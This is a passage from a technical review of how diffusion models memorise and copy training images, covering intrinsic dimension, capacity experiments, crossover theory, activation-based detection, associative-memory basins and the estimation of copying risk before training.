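*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of risk using local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still belong to the distribution. This dimension is five for the pictures of a single disk in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment. The dimension a model has learned at an image is zero if the model can only reproduce that image exactly, and small but not zero if it reproduces the layout and varies the colours, as in a template copy.

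A low learned dimension can have two causes:

- In overfitting-driven memorisation, the learned dimension is lower than the dimension of the data. More training data or a better inductive bias can help.
- In data-driven memorisation, the dimension of the data is itself low, and the model has learned it correctly. The remedy is to change the data, for example by removing duplicates.

They illustrated both with 100 training points in the plane, drawn from a circle and from a single point at its centre. By chance, one training point lay alone on a stretch of the circle. The model produced near-exact copies of that point and of the centre. Only the copies of the isolated point were errors, because the true dimension is 1 there and 0 at the centre. Comparing training and held-out likelihoods wouldn't reveal the copying at the centre, because held-out data contain the same point.

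The framework also explains the effect of captions. A caption adds constraints, so it can't increase the dimension. A prompt containing the title of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* leaves few valid pictures, even for a model that has learned the distribution perfectly.

Duplicates are harder to classify. Ross and colleagues count them as data-driven, because independent draws can repeat an image exactly only if the source gives that image a positive probability. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) instead attributes them to biased sampling and excludes them from the properties of the data. The second view fits better when the repeats come from careless collection, but removing them helps in either case.

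Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images from a diffusion model and 50,000 from a GAN, both trained on CIFAR-10, and labelled the likely copies by hand. Exact copies came mostly from regions where the training data had a low dimension. For the diffusion model's partial copies, the data had an ordinary dimension but the model had learned a lower one, as in overfitting. On Stable Diffusion, 86 images known to be memorised had lower learned dimensions than most of about 4,250 others, but no method could estimate the dimension of the data at that scale, so the cause remained unclear. Simple images, such as those with plain backgrounds, also have low dimensions whether or not the model copies them.

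### The largest training set a model can copy

To compare models, Gu and colleagues define effective model memorisation as the largest n at which at least 90% of samples are copies. They estimate it by training the same network on subsets of different sizes, with 40,000 passes through each. For their standard network on CIFAR-10, the result depended strongly on the size of the images:

| Image width in pixels | Numbers per image | Largest set copied | Numbers in that set |
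|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 images | 3.1 million |
| 16 | 768 | just over 4,000 images | just over 3.1 million |
| 8 | 192 | about 8,000 images | 1.5 million |

The number of images varies eightfold, but the total amount of data varies only about twofold. We would expect this if the network could store a roughly fixed amount of data, as Morris and colleagues found for language models, but three sizes are too few to establish a rule.

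Making the network two and a half times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by about six, raised the largest set from 1,000 images to about 5,000. Depth had a weaker and less regular effect. The largest set was between 1,000 and 2,000 images for a deep network with 138 million parameters and about 5,000 for a wide one with 219 million, so the number of parameters alone doesn't predict the result.

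Other design choices affected copying. A U-Net's skip connections carry detail around its compressed middle layers. When only one of them was kept, at full resolution, over 90% of outputs were still copies with 1,000 training images. Changing how the network encodes the noise level lowered copying considerably. Strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters, nearly eliminated it. With 2,000 training images, the copy rate was 61% without weight decay, 36% with a value of 0.01 and 0.03% with 0.05. Strong weight decay may also make the generated pictures worse, so a low copy rate alone doesn't show that the network generalises.

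These results also suggest that capacity, as well as training time, limited copying in the standard network. With a fixed number of passes, the number of training steps grows in proportion to n, so under the linear rule every training set would have about the same chance of being copied. But the copy rate fell from 92% with 1,000 images to 61% with 2,000 and about 10% with 5,000. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the linear rule describes when copying begins, and copying may take longer to spread through a larger set.

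When Gu and colleagues mixed more varied dog pictures into a training set of dogs, the largest set the network could copy became slightly smaller. This need not contradict Merger and Goldt, who compared images within one model, while Gu and colleagues compared how much separate models could store. A varied collection can be harder to store as a whole, and its most isolated images can still be the ones a model copies.

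### Predicting the crossover from training losses

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tried to calculate the model size at which copying takes over. Their data come from K Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with standard deviation s. Their model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussian components, and training adjusts the components' centres and shared width. The model can represent the data distribution when M = K and can store all n training examples when M = n.

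They compare two solutions, the correct denoiser and one that stores M of the n examples exactly. At noise level σ, their training losses exceed the minimum by approximately

correct denoiser: d·s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

partial copy: C·(1 − M/n)·d·s²

where C is between 1 and 2. The loss of the partial copy comes from the examples it hasn't stored, for which it returns a stored example or a blend of several. Their hypothesis is that a trained model copies when the partial copy has the lower loss. At a single noise level, this happens above

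M = n·(1 − σ²/(C(s² + σ²)))

For example, if σ = s/2 and C = 1, the crossover is at 0.8n. A model with room for half the examples would then generalise, because storing half of them gives a higher training loss than learning the clusters.

A real loss combines many noise levels, so the prediction depends on how each is weighted. Buchanan and colleagues trained models for many combinations of n, d and K, and recorded the smallest M at which at least half the samples were copies. They then fitted the weights so the predicted crossovers matched these values. For combinations left out of the fit, the predicted crossover was within one or two components of the observed one, which was always close to 0.8n.

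This supports the prediction that the crossover grows in proportion to n. It is weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because the value 0.8 came from fitting, and any theory with one adjustable fraction could have matched it. A similar transition appeared in synthetic images made by colouring outlines of clothing. But in these models, one component stores one example, and nobody knows how many components a U-Net of a given size corresponds to. The formula therefore can't yet give the critical size of a practical image generator.

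### Signs of stored examples inside the network

In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for stored examples in a network's activations, the values its internal units take for a given input. They analysed a two-layer denoiser at a fixed noise level. If the network has at least as many hidden units as there are training examples, and the examples are well separated, one possible solution stores a scaled copy of each example in the weights of one unit. A noisy version of that example strongly activates this unit and hardly any others. With many examples per cluster and fewer units, the weights instead capture the main directions of variation, and activity spreads over several units.

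If the data contain both duplicated images and large, varied clusters, the network can store the duplicates and generalise on the rest. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training always finds them. In experiments, the network's weights contained the faces themselves after training on five faces, but general patterns after training on 10,000.

For large models, the standard deviation of the activations in an intermediate layer measures how concentrated the activity is. This measure was compared with one based on Ross and colleagues' approach, using equal numbers of copied and new images. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen new image.

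| Model | AUROC, activations | AUROC, geometric | Copies found at 1% false alarms, activations | Copies found at 1% false alarms, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 0.995 | 0.971 | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.713 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

Neither method needs the prompt or a search of the training set. But as with SSCD, if one image in a thousand were a copy, only about 9% of the Stable Diffusion images flagged from their activations would be copies.

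Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, instead studies how strongly generation pulls towards particular pictures. An associative memory is a network that stores patterns as resting states. If it starts from a damaged pattern, it moves to a nearby resting state. The starting points that lead to the same resting state form its basin of attraction. A memory that stores too many patterns also develops spurious states, resting states that match no stored pattern.

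The empirical optimum has the same mathematical form as a modern associative memory whose stored patterns are the training examples. With training points −1 and +1, it has one resting state at 0 when the noise level is 1 or more, and two resting states near the training points when the noise is low. At zero noise the only resting states are the training examples, so a trained network with spurious resting states at the end of generation has departed from the optimum.

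In *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), Pham, Raya and colleagues trained diffusion models on four image collections, using training sets of 38 sizes for each, starting at two images. They generated four times as many samples as there were training images and sorted them into three groups. Memorised samples matched a training image, spurious samples matched another sample but no training image, and generalised samples matched neither. As the training set grew, generalised samples replaced memorised ones, and spurious samples were most common in between. One spurious sample was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although the training set contained no such shirt. Wider networks made the transition to generalised samples at larger training set sizes.

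Spurious samples are novel, but they appear too often, so a model that produces many of them has poor fidelity. Their measured share depends on the number of samples generated, since a larger batch contains more repeats.

Pham measured each sample's basin by adding noise to the sample and finding the highest noise level from which the model still recovered it. Memorised samples had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, and generalised samples had almost none. This partly follows from the definitions, because a sample can recur only if many starting points lead to it. A second measure, the curvature around each sample, separated the groups on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10.

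Pham also trained text diffusion models with 24, 135 and 384 million parameters, replaced some tokens in a sentence at random and measured how many the model restored. When trained on little data, the models restored training sentences perfectly and failed on unseen ones. The two rates converged as the training data grew, but the largest model needed far more data to reach that point. Even then, the models restored many individual tokens with high confidence. Pham interprets this as a mix of recall and creation within one sentence, but some of those tokens may be easy to predict.

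### Estimating the risk before training

Activations and basins are available only after training. Before training, a developer could estimate the risk in four steps:

1. Search the data for near-duplicates with a copy detector, record how often each image occurs, and remove the extra copies.
2. Count how many different images share each caption or label, and mark those with a caption of their own.
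3. Rank the remaining images by their average distance to their ten nearest neighbours, both in the whole set and among images with similar captions.
4. Train the planned network on several small subsets, with the planned number of passes and realistic captions. Record how the copy rate falls as n grows, and repeat this at two or three widths.

The first three steps rank images by risk, but none of these studies converts such a ranking into a probability that each image will be copied. The ranking also depends on the choice of distance measure. Merger and Goldt measured distance between pixels, but point out that a network may in effect compare images in a space of its own, where the isolated examples differ from those in pixel space.

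The fourth step requires extrapolating from thousands of images to millions. Small subsets also misrepresent both main causes of copying. A random 1% of the data contains, on average, only one copy of an image that occurs 100 times, so a trial run won't show the effect of any duplicates that the first step missed. Sampling also removes most of each image's neighbours, which makes ordinary images look more isolated than they are in the full set. After training, the developer still has to prompt the model with the captions of the highest-ranked images and search the results for copies.
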